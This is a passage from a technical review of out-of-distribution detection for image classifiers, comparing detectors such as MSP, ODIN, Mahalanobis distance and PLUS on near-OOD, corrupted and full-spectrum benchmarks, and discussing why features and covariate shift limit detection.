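| The other 20 CIFAR-100 classes | 84.1% → 81.1% | 80.4% → 78.3% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 84.4% → 46.3% | 81.0% → 48.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 98.5% → 1.2% | 100.0% → 0.4% |

On the DenseNet, ODIN raised AUROC for the held-out classes only from 76.6% to 77.8%. MSP did about equally badly on the held-out classes and the shrunken photographs, but ODIN nearly halved FPR95 only on the photographs. Resizing noise in the photographs may be part of the reason, since a detector can respond to it as well as to the objects.

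Generalised ODIN's lead over MSP also depends on where the unknown images come from. When Wang and colleagues took them from six other collections, Generalised ODIN had an average AUROC of 97.2%, compared with 93.4% for MSP. When the unknown images were held-out classes from the training collection or came from the closely related CIFAR-100, Generalised ODIN scored 86.2% and MSP 88.9%.

### Features the classifier never needed

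In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues argue that these inputs escape detection because of how classifiers learn, so a better score can't solve the problem. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes. An unknown class may differ from all of them in some other way, but training doesn't require the network to represent that difference. Images of the unknown class can then produce the same features as images of a known one, in which case no distance between features can separate them. Neither can MSP or the energy score, because both use logits calculated from the same features.

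To demonstrate this, they trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Telling a cat from an aeroplane or a truck requires only features that many animals share, and the features of dogs, which the network had never seen, overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

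An unknown class can also escape detection without looking much like a known one. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It confidently labelled many of them "truck", and its confidence scores for dogs were nearly indistinguishable from those for real trucks. People would call a dog a far-OOD input for this classifier, but the network's features placed dogs close to trucks.

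Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation after each of its four main blocks, to find where unfamiliar inputs begin to differ from familiar ones. Pictures of the other six classes produced nearly the same activations as familiar test pictures in the early blocks and differed only in the later ones. Pictures of house numbers already differed in the early blocks. To detect an unknown class from the same dataset, a detector must therefore rely mostly on the late features, which the known classes have shaped most.

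### How much of the difference the features contain

The AUROC of 53.7% shows that one distance failed to detect the dogs, but the features may still have contained the information needed to detect them. To check, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle*, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of ID and OOD features. They tested it on held-out features from four ImageNet networks (two ResNets and two vision transformers). The OOD sets were Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet-21K classes that don't overlap with the 1,000 training classes.

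They also computed the Mahalanobis distance in a reduced space. They found the main directions of variation in the ID and OOD features combined, and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. Writing $A$ for AUROC as a fraction, the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis detector then splits into three parts:

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{reduced}} - A_{\text{Maha}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{reduced}})}_{\text{the rest}}.$$

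Suppose the ordinary distance has an AUROC of 76%, the reduced one 88% and the oracle 92%. The ordinary distance is then 24 points short of a perfect score, of which 8 come from indistinguishable features (100 − 92), 12 from irrelevant features (88 − 76) and 4 from other causes (92 − 88).

Reducing the space raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But choosing the directions required OOD images, and the choice didn't carry over to other OOD sets. With the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which are designed to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone, gave little or no improvement on the transformers.

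Li and colleagues use a linear oracle, so their claim that the first part of the error is irreducible for any feature-based method is too strong. If familiar features formed a tight ball with unfamiliar ones on all sides, a linear classifier would do little better than chance, but distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly. A more flexible oracle might therefore find differences that the linear one missed. The estimate also applies only to the network's penultimate features, and earlier layers may contain more information.

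Balachandran independently measured the same kind of gap in experiments that included scanned documents and text. In 19 settings without leaked classes, a linear classifier given the OOD labels reached an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector without those labels matched it. When he held out résumés from a document classifier, for example, the linear classifier reached 99.2%, while a Mahalanobis-type detector using the same measurements reached 88.8%.

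The hardest class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the classifier trained with OOD labels reached 88.2% and the detectors only 51% to 60%. Balachandran calls such classes "decodable but not detectable". However, the labels make the task much easier, because the classifier can learn from them which difference to use. A high score with labels shows that the information is present, but not that a method without them could find it.

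### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Another weakness of scores computed from the logits is that they mostly measure how sure the classifier is about which known label fits best. Li and colleagues point out that this is different from whether the input belongs to any known class. The classifier can be unsure how to label a familiar input, yet confident in the label it gives an unfamiliar one.

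Many ordinary ImageNet photographs are of the first kind. A picture of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, each of which is an ImageNet class. Li and colleagues used human annotations of how many labels fit each picture, and found that networks make much less certain predictions for pictures with several valid labels. When they compared only these pictures with ImageNet-OOD, the logit-based scores had an AUROC of about 60%, so a photograph of a known object scored lower than a photograph of an unknown one in about 40 of every 100 pairs. Low confidence is reasonable when several labels are correct, but rejecting such a picture is a false alarm if the goal is to detect new classes.

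The striped pictures in Textures are of the second kind. The networks were about as confident on them as on ImageNet photographs, and every logit-based score detected them at close to chance level. Stripes may be strong evidence for certain known classes, such as zebra. These pictures are far-OOD by content, so this failure too depends more on the network's features than on how similar the classes look to people.

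Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the other logit-based scores also averaged over 60%. Ambiguous ID pictures contribute to these high rates. The threshold must accept 95% of ID pictures, so if many of them score low because they show several known objects, the threshold has to be lower, and OOD pictures with moderate scores also pass.

Results vary widely around these averages, depending on the network and the score. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP accepted 77% of the unknown pictures with a ResNet-50 but 56% with the largest DINOv2 model, a vision transformer trained on a large collection of unlabelled images. Using the maximum logit instead lowered the DINOv2 figure to 45%.

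A language experiment in the same paper is less convincing. Li and colleagues used a model trained on Multi-NLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Logit-based detectors accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, which is no better than random scoring. But SNLI has the same task and three answers, with sentences taken from image captions. This is a covariate shift, so a detector meant to find new classes should accept those pairs. The 83% to 88% acceptance rate on QNLI, which consists of questions and passages, is better evidence.

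### Better classifiers

If missing features are the problem, a more accurate classifier might help, because it has to learn finer features. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and new-class detection on small datasets. They then repeated the comparison on ImageNet with two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, one similar to the known classes and one less similar. Across many architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for the similar classes and 0.63 for the less similar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

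Calibration has been proposed as the reason networks with a lower test error are better at detecting unknown classes. With unlimited data, the standard training loss leads to perfectly calibrated probabilities, and a network with a lower test error is presumably closer to that ideal. Its low-confidence predictions should then be better signs of an error, and any prediction for an input from an unknown class is an error.

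Good calibration doesn't ensure that a classifier will detect unfamiliar inputs. Calibration concerns inputs from the training distribution, so a perfectly calibrated dog-and-cat classifier could still give every fox a 99% probability of being a dog. Finer features are a more plausible explanation for why some classifiers detect inputs close to their training classes. To tell more than a hundred breeds of dog apart, an ImageNet classifier has to represent details that can also reveal an unknown breed.

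Part of the correlation is also simple arithmetic. If a classifier labels a fraction $a$ of the ID images correctly, a detector's AUROC is

$$A = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the two terms on the right compare OOD images with correctly and wrongly labelled ID images. For MSP, Krumpl and colleagues measured 90.7% and 67.7%. If those figures stay fixed, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% raises MSP's AUROC by 2.3 points without making any single image easier to detect. For GRAM, whose two figures are equal, it adds nothing.

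In Krumpl and colleagues' experiment, though, both component figures rose with accuracy up to about 76%, that of an ordinary ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The arithmetic is therefore only part of the explanation. The rise was steep for MSP and modest for nearest neighbours.

Wang and colleagues report a positive relation on small datasets and a negative one on large datasets. They fitted each line to results from only four training methods, two of which used outlier exposure. The negative relation may therefore have more to do with those methods than with accuracy.

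Li and colleagues compared 54 networks from many architectures and found that MSP's AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, results on ImageNet-OOD varied widely. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better than others with nearly the same accuracy, because ImageNet-OOD takes its classes from that collection. Vaze and colleagues give the same caveat about their vision transformer's unusually good result. Accuracy seems to help up to roughly the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, and beyond that the pretraining data matter more.

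### Larger pretraining, ensembles and an "unknown" class

Pretraining on a wide range of images addresses the missing features directly, because the network learns distinctions that its final list of classes doesn't require. Li and colleagues measured the effect on twelve models and found that the error from indistinguishable features fell slowly as the models grew. It was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD with the largest DINOv2 model.

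Faulty ID labels may account for some of that. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that about 3% of ImageNet's validation images show an unknown object or are too ambiguous to use, so these are unlikely to explain all of it. The best of six existing detectors also stayed below the oracle at every model size, and using OOD images to choose the directions closed much of the gap. As models grow, the difficulty therefore shifts from having useful features towards finding them.

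Combining several kinds of evidence helps only sometimes. Li and colleagues put MSP and the Mahalanobis score on a common scale and added them. The sum improved detection on Textures for some models but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Another proposal is to use an ensemble of networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. For networks with parameters $\theta$, the total uncertainty about the label splits into

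$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta\mid x),$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and the second measures how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, because fewer parameter values still fit the data, while unknown classes remain just as common. They tested this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and detection did get worse with more training data.

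That experiment varied only the last layer and kept the features fixed. Familiar data can determine one linear layer almost completely, but whole networks can agree on every familiar image and still differ elsewhere, so separately trained networks in an ensemble may still disagree about new classes. Vaze and colleagues improved new-class detection on TinyImageNet by using an ensemble. But an ensemble can't help if training has made all its networks insensitive to whatever distinguishes a fox from a dog.

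An explicit "unknown" class trains the network to learn such differences, but only for the examples it sees in training. In the earlier experiment with keyboards and porcupines, that was enough to detect cans but not hamsters. Outlier exposure has the same limitation. When Wang and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet classifier, AUROC on the similar unknown classes rose from 75.1% to 75.6% with scenes as outliers, but fell to 72.6% with general web photographs.

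### Limits in principle and limits of current features

Some of the difficulty would remain even with perfect features, because the best detector depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve around 2. The ratio of the two densities is

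$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \exp(2x - 2),$$

so the best score is $-x$, which has an AUROC of 92.1%. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the same score would have an AUROC of only 7.9%. Someone who knows only the familiar distribution can use its density, which ranks inputs by their distance from 0. That yields 85.5% in both cases.

Not knowing the unfamiliar distribution lowers performance by about 7 points in this example, and more training data can't recover the loss. The loss can be much larger with hundreds of features, most of which are irrelevant to a given unknown class. A more accurate model of the familiar data may even make detection worse. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis distance with an identity matrix, the model fitted ImageNet features less well, but AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

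Detection is also limited in principle because training images don't determine which differences count. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten of cat. If it contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A score based on breed frequency would then rate every dog as less familiar than any cat, which makes it unsuitable for finding new species. Someone has to specify whether the detector should look for new breeds or new species.

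Indistinguishable features, by contrast, are a limit of a particular network. The classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks couldn't detect dogs, but a network that had also learned to tell dogs from cats would have the features to do so. Even for the problem of irrelevant features, *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) demonstrates a partial solution, called PLUS, that needs no OOD images.

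PLUS first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each feature vector as a weighted sum of at most 32 directions from a learned list of 6,144. For each class $c$, it selects the 16 directions that training images of that class use most, and builds from them a set of perpendicular axes $Q_c$. It then measures how unusual a new image is for its predicted class $\hat y$ along those axes:

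$$z(x) = \big\lVert \Sigma_{\hat y}^{-1/2}\big(Q_{\hat y}^\top(\bar\phi(x) - b) - \mu_{\hat y}\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $\bar\phi(x)$ is the feature vector scaled to length 1, and $b$ is a fixed offset. The mean $\mu_{\hat y}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{\hat y}$ come only from training images of the predicted class. If one breed has a standard deviation of 0.5 along an axis and another has 2, a deviation of 1 along that axis adds 4 to $z$ for the first breed and 0.25 for the second. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance uses the same covariance for every class, so it would treat the two deviations alike. PLUS rescales both $z$ and the score of an existing detector, then subtracts half the rescaled $z$ from the rescaled score.

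This raised near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven ImageNet networks. The best result rose from 78.2% to 81.3% on a ResNet-50, and from 80.1% to 81.5% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Sixteen random directions did no better than the detector that Shin and Kim used for comparison, so the choice of directions matters. On far-OOD sets, the method occasionally made detection worse, by at most about 1.8 points.

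The familiar images therefore contain some information about which features will be useful, but using it recovered only one to three points at the top of the range. EVA02-L's results in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests suggest that better pretraining has made a larger difference, although that network had probably seen many of the "unknown" classes. Most errors on the standard near-OOD tests thus seem to come from the features of the networks in common use. This may not be true of the harder Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures, on which even EVA02-L did badly. An oracle trained on some of them could show how much of the error comes from the features, but with only 655 pictures the estimate would be rough.

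## Why detectors mistake corrupted inputs for unfamiliar ones

Detectors miss new classes because they give them scores that are too high. They can also reject pictures of known classes, because blur, noise or a change of style lowers the scores of those pictures, often below those of clear pictures of new classes. A detector trained on dogs but not foxes can then reject a blurred dog and accept a clear fox.

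### One score for two kinds of shift

For new-class detection, a score should fall when the class is unknown and stay high when only the appearance has changed, but most scores fall in both cases. If the scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold can reject every input from an unknown class while accepting every known-class input whose appearance has changed.

Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 4 for clear pets, 2 for foxes and 1.5 for blurred dogs. The AUROC for clear pets against foxes is 92%, which would look good in a benchmark. A threshold that accepts 95% of the clear pets rejects 64% of the foxes, but also 80% of the blurred dogs. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the blurred dogs also accepts 98% of the foxes.

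How far a score falls depends on what it measures. Suppose blur halves every logit in a classifier of dogs, cats and teapots.

| Picture | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 12, 2, 0 | over 99.9% | 12 |
| Blurred dog | 6, 1, 0 | 99.1% | 6 |
| Clear fox | 8, 5, 2 | 95.0% | 8 |

MSP ranks the blurred dog above the fox because the "dog" logit is still far above the others in the blurred picture. The maximum logit reverses that order because blur has lowered the logits overall. Distances between features can rise even more easily, since a shift in any direction may move an image away from the training data, whether or not it affects the label. But if blur had cut the gap between "dog" and "cat" to 2, MSP would also have ranked the blurred dog below the fox.

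### Photographs and sketches in DomainNet

Hsu and colleagues tested the two shifts separately in the Generalised ODIN paper. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 of the 345 object classes in DomainNet, a dataset that includes several styles of image. The OOD images were photographs of the other 172 classes, drawings of the known classes, and drawings of the new ones. They did not tune any detector's settings on OOD images. The table gives AUROC.

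| OOD images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalised ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| Sketches, known classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| Sketches, new classes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| Infographics, known classes | 79.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| Infographics, new classes | 82.1 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 90.9 |
| Quick doodles, known classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
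| Quick doodles, new classes | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 97.4 |

MSP scored about five points higher than both versions of ODIN on photographs of new classes. The order reversed on sketches of known classes, where Generalised ODIN scored nine points higher than MSP.

Style also affected detection more than class did. For Generalised ODIN, replacing photographs of new classes with sketches of new classes raised AUROC by 19.3 points. Replacing sketches of known classes with sketches of new ones raised it by 4.6 points, and the same replacement with doodles changed it by half a point.

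With the threshold set to accept 95% of photographs of known classes, Generalised ODIN rejected 37.5% of sketches of those classes but only 14.0% of photographs of new classes. MSP rejected 20.1% and 15.3%, respectively. Generalised ODIN also rejected 83.1% of doodles of known classes. Hsu and colleagues counted the rejected sketches as successes, whereas full-spectrum detection would count them as errors.

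Hsu and colleagues concede that a model generally can't tell the two kinds of shift apart, and they use a single variable for both. They don't report how accurately the network labelled the drawings, so some of the rejections may have correctly caught drawings it would have mislabelled, especially among the doodles, which look least like photographs.

### A test set with little change of appearance

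Most OOD test sets differ from the training set in both content and appearance, because they come from other sources. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to isolate the effect of new classes. Its 31,807 pictures in 637 classes come from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K.

They removed every class that contains, or belongs to, one of the 1,000 known classes, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because the category tree is unreliable there ("herbivore" isn't listed as a parent of "cattle"). Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and another six hours removing mislabelled pictures. They dropped "viola" because it looks like "violin", and "aqualung" because nearly all its pictures show scuba divers, a known class. The resulting test is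 cleaner than earlier ones, but it has no foxes or unknown dog breeds, so it leaves out some of the hardest new classes.

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Images of new classes came from ImageNet-OOD. Images of known classes were either ordinary pictures or came from one of three shifted sets: ImageNet-C, which has corrupted pictures; ImageNet-R, which has paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions; and ImageNet-Sketch, which has black-and-white drawings. The table gives the average AUROC for new-class detection.

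| Detector | Ordinary pictures | Corrupted | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Maximum cosine | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ASH-B | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
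| Nearest neighbours | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

Every detector did worse than chance on renditions and sketches. The nearest-neighbour detector scored a sketch of a known object lower than a photograph of an unknown one in about 74% of pairs. MSP had the highest figure in all three shifted columns, although the maximum cosine nearly matched it on corrupted pictures.

Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than MSP is. The evidence is strongest for the maximum logit, energy and ViM, which match MSP on ordinary pictures but fall further on shifted ones. On renditions, for example, energy lost 41 points and MSP lost 32. The nearest-neighbour detector lost only 22 points, but it started at 59.3%, so it scored very low on shifted pictures partly because it was already weak on ordinary ones.

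### Rejections of correctly labelled pictures

Because networks mislabel many corrupted pictures, Yang and colleagues also measured how often each detector rejected pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, which a detector should accept under either goal. For this measurement, they set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures.

| Detector | Ordinary pictures | Corrupted | Renditions |
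|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Maximum logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ReAct | 27.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0 | 91.7 | 80.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |

ViM rejected a larger share of the correctly labelled corrupted pictures than of the new-class pictures it was meant to reject. MSP did best but still rejected more than half of the correctly labelled corrupted pictures. Caution about wrong labels can't justify these rejections, since all the labels were right.

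MSP does better when AUROC is measured for failure detection, which compares correctly labelled pictures with all others. With corrupted pictures and ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 80.8%, compared with 76.9% for the maximum logit, 75.5% for energy and 51.9% for nearest neighbours. MSP was also the best of the nine detectors with renditions (76.1%), sketches (76.8%) and ordinary pictures (86.9%).

MSP's AUROC on corrupted pictures rises from 55.5% to 80.8% when the goal changes, even though its scores stay the same. The classifier misclassifies many of the corrupted pictures that MSP ranks low.

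This also explains how a detector can score higher on ordinary benchmarks without getting better at recognising new classes. The maximum logit was slightly worse than MSP at separating correctly labelled ImageNet pictures from ImageNet-OOD (an AUROC of 86.3% against 86.9%). Its improvement came from giving higher scores to *mislabelled* ImageNet pictures, which it separated from the new classes with an AUROC of 61.8%, against 54.7% for MSP.

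### How appearance alone moves a score

The ImageNet-OOD paper gives the example of an ostrich photograph. A ResNet-50 labelled it correctly with a probability of almost 100%, and MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored it above 99% of the new-class pictures in ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the bird. The label stayed the same and the probability was still 98%, which was higher than for 95.3% of those pictures. But the energy score now exceeded only 83.7% of them, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%.

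A single picture is weak evidence, so they also compared renditions with new-class photographs that were about equally far from the training set. They used a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, to measure each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K picture, and divided each collection into 100 groups by that distance. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions more easily than the new classes. For MSP, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

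The result depends on the network that measured the distances. If its features respond more to objects than to style, a rendition could be further from the training photographs than measured. The statistical test also compares the two fitted lines at a distance of zero, which is an extrapolation if few images have distances near zero.

In a third experiment, Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. No images are familiar to an untrained network, so they argue that a sound detector should perform at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they gave severely blurred images lower scores than ordinary ones and severely noisy images higher scores. Results were similar on random DenseNet and Wide ResNet networks, except that ViM did not show the pattern on the DenseNet.

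A plausible reason is that blur removes contrast between neighbouring pixels and noise adds it, which changes the size of the activations even in a network with random filters. This can't be the whole explanation for trained networks, because the random networks scored renditions as more familiar than ordinary photographs, whereas the trained ones scored them as less familiar. Training must therefore account for this reversal.

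Sensitivity to appearance can improve benchmark results when the unfamiliar pictures come from a different source. On OpenImage-O, whose pictures come from another collection, ViM beat MSP by 4.3 points and ASH-B beat it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's lead disappeared and ASH-B fell 0.3 points behind MSP. Yang and colleagues looked at the pictures on which the detectors disagreed most with MSP and found that ViM tended to reject textures and ASH-B tended to reject pictures with text, both of which are more common in OpenImage-O.

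ODIN's advantage shrank in the same way. With $T = 1000$ and no perturbation, it beat MSP on a ResNet-50 by 3.4 points on OpenImage-O but only 1.2 on ImageNet-OOD, and adding the perturbation slightly reduced both gains. In failure detection on ImageNet-OOD, ODIN scored 84.6% and MSP 86.8%.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* concludes that existing detectors have relied mostly on covariate shift, although they are meant to find semantic shift. Relying on covariate shift works on far-OOD data, where the images usually differ in both ways. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes an ensemble detector, likewise notes that far-OOD sets contain a large covariate shift that makes them easier to recognise.

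But a change of appearance doesn't always make new classes easier to detect. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) divided ImageNet-21K into subsets by the size of each shift, and detectors did best where the semantic shift was large and the covariate shift small. In DomainNet, inputs with both shifts were the easiest to detect. The two tests cover different ranges of appearance, since DomainNet goes from photographs to drawings. A moderate change of appearance may disturb a score without consistently lowering it.

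### Losses in full-spectrum benchmarks

The full-spectrum version of the OpenOOD benchmark adds corrupted pictures, renditions and newly collected photographs of the known classes (ImageNet-V2) to the ID data. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 falls from 76.2% to 54.4% on this mixture. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet-1K for MSP, GradNorm and SHE. GradNorm's score is based on the size of the gradients of the last layer's weights, and SHE compares an image's features with a stored template for the class.

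| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

Most detectors lose more than ten points on near-OOD data. MOS loses the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. It uses special training in which the model learns to sort inputs into groups of classes and then into individual classes. Versions of ASH did best among the methods that Guglielmo and Masana compared in full-spectrum tests on ImageNet and ImageNet-200.

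MSP loses more than GradNorm here, so although MSP was the most robust of nine detectors in the ImageNet-OOD tests, that ranking doesn't extend to every newer method. But robustness to a change of appearance isn't enough, because a detector can lose little in a full-spectrum test partly by responding weakly to new classes as well. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, GradNorm's AUROC hardly changed with the size of the semantic shift. On ImageNet-OOD, with ordinary pictures as the ID set, Yang and colleagues measured 73.8% for GradNorm and 79.2% for MSP.

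The fall in accuracy also worsens MSP's results on this test, because MSP gives low scores to many of the pictures the classifier mislabels, and the test requires it to accept them.

### When the outputs cannot tell two groups apart

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Semantic or Covariate?* that some OOD tests are impossible for a post-hoc detector because the classifier has learned to ignore the relevant difference. To demonstrate this, they trained one ResNet-18 to classify 100 ImageNet dog breeds separately, and another to treat the same 100 breeds as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. They then tested whether detectors could tell 26 new breeds from the 100 familiar ones. The last column shows how well the second network detected new kinds of object. All figures are AUROC.

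| Detector | Breeds separate, new breeds | Breeds merged, new breeds | Breeds merged, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.2 | 50.8 | 82.4 |
| ODIN | 74.5 | 52.3 | 81.6 |
| Energy | 74.9 | 51.5 | 81.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 75.4 | 48.4 | 81.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 74.1 | 50.0 | 77.4 |

Merging the labels reduced detection of new breeds to chance, although both tests used the same pictures of familiar and new dogs. Detection using the merged network's energy score stayed near 50% throughout training.

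Their theory uses a simplified model in which each class $i$ is a bell-shaped cloud of points with mean $\mu_i$ and the same spread in every direction. With equally common classes, the best classifier satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_j(x)} = (\mu_i - \mu_j)^\top x - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert\mu_i\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_j\rVert^2\big).$$

Only the component of $x$ along the differences between class means affects the result. Long and colleagues call the space spanned by these differences the *semantic space* and the remaining directions the *covariate space*. In the earlier example with two features, the semantic space is the first axis, which separates dogs from cats, so an unusual value of the second feature doesn't change the probabilities.

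Given two assumptions about training, the outputs of a trained linear classifier provably have the same distribution for any two groups whose means coincide in the semantic space, so no score computed from those outputs can separate the groups. In a simulation with four features, shifting a new class only within the covariate space gave AUROC figures between 50% and 52%. Adding a shift within the semantic space raised MSP's AUROC to about 79%, regardless of shifts in the other directions.

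The conclusion that such cases are intractable for *any* post-hoc detector goes further than the proof. A detector that uses features can also use the second axis, which is how the Mahalanobis distance flagged the unusual second feature. Long and colleagues left such methods out of the simulation. Two feature-based detectors did fail in the breed experiment, which suggests that the network had discarded much of the information about breeds. Their failure doesn't prove this, because a distance can miss information that a classifier trained with OOD labels would find.

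The theorem covers any two groups, so it also applies to corrupted and unfamiliar inputs. A corruption that changed only the covariate space would not change the outputs, so a detector that uses them would correctly accept the picture. The low scores on ImageNet-C therefore suggest that real corruptions also change the features that separate the classes. Blur that hides a husky's markings makes those features less like a husky's, and an unknown breed may have the same features. If the two groups coincide in those features, no score computed from the outputs can separate them.

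Long and colleagues propose that benchmarks include a new class only if it differs from every known class by some minimum amount in semantic space. This would remove impossible tests, and it is reasonable to count a beagle as just another dog for the merged network. But whether a beagle counts as new would then depend on how someone grouped the training labels, and a user who needs to find new breeds would still need a different network. Long and colleagues acknowledge having no proof for nonlinear networks or for classes with other shapes.

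### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still count rejecting corrupted pictures as a success. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R among the OOD sets to be detected. So does *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for 21 post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50. The second paper's results can also be read as a measure of false alarms. The table gives the AUROC for separating ordinary ImageNet pictures from near-OOD new classes and from two shifted versions of the known classes.

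| Detector | New classes, near-OOD | Corrupted | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 78.5 | 80.5 |
| ODIN | 74.8 | 76.8 | 85.5 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 82.5 | 87.0 |
| ViM | 72.1 | 84.9 | 87.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| GRAM | 61.7 | 88.0 | 81.8 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 80.1 | 69.7 |

All seven detectors separated corrupted known objects from ordinary pictures more easily than they separated new classes. GRAM was the best of the 21 at flagging corrupted pictures and among the worst at finding new classes. The detectors reacted much less to ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs of the same classes in an ordinary style. None exceeded 59% there, so coming from a different collection doesn't by itself lower the scores much.

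This confirms the earlier pattern with different new classes, but on an old type of network. The effect is much weaker in a large image-text model. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) tested a large version of CLIP on six sets of new classes while changing the pictures of the known classes. The paper compared NegLabel, using 40,000 negative words, with its own method, also called ClusterMine, which groups the training pictures by similarity, names each group from a dictionary and uses the remaining words as negative labels, so it doesn't need the real class names.

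| Pictures of known classes | NegLabel, AUROC | NegLabel, FPR95 | ClusterMine, AUROC | ClusterMine, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 92.3 | 35.3 | 94.6 | 25.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 90.5 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 31.9 |
| Sketches | 93.1 | 40.3 | 92.5 | 30.9 |
| Renditions | 91.7 | 41.4 | 90.8 | 37.5 |
| Corrupted | 86.3 | 54.9 | 88.9 | 49.2 |

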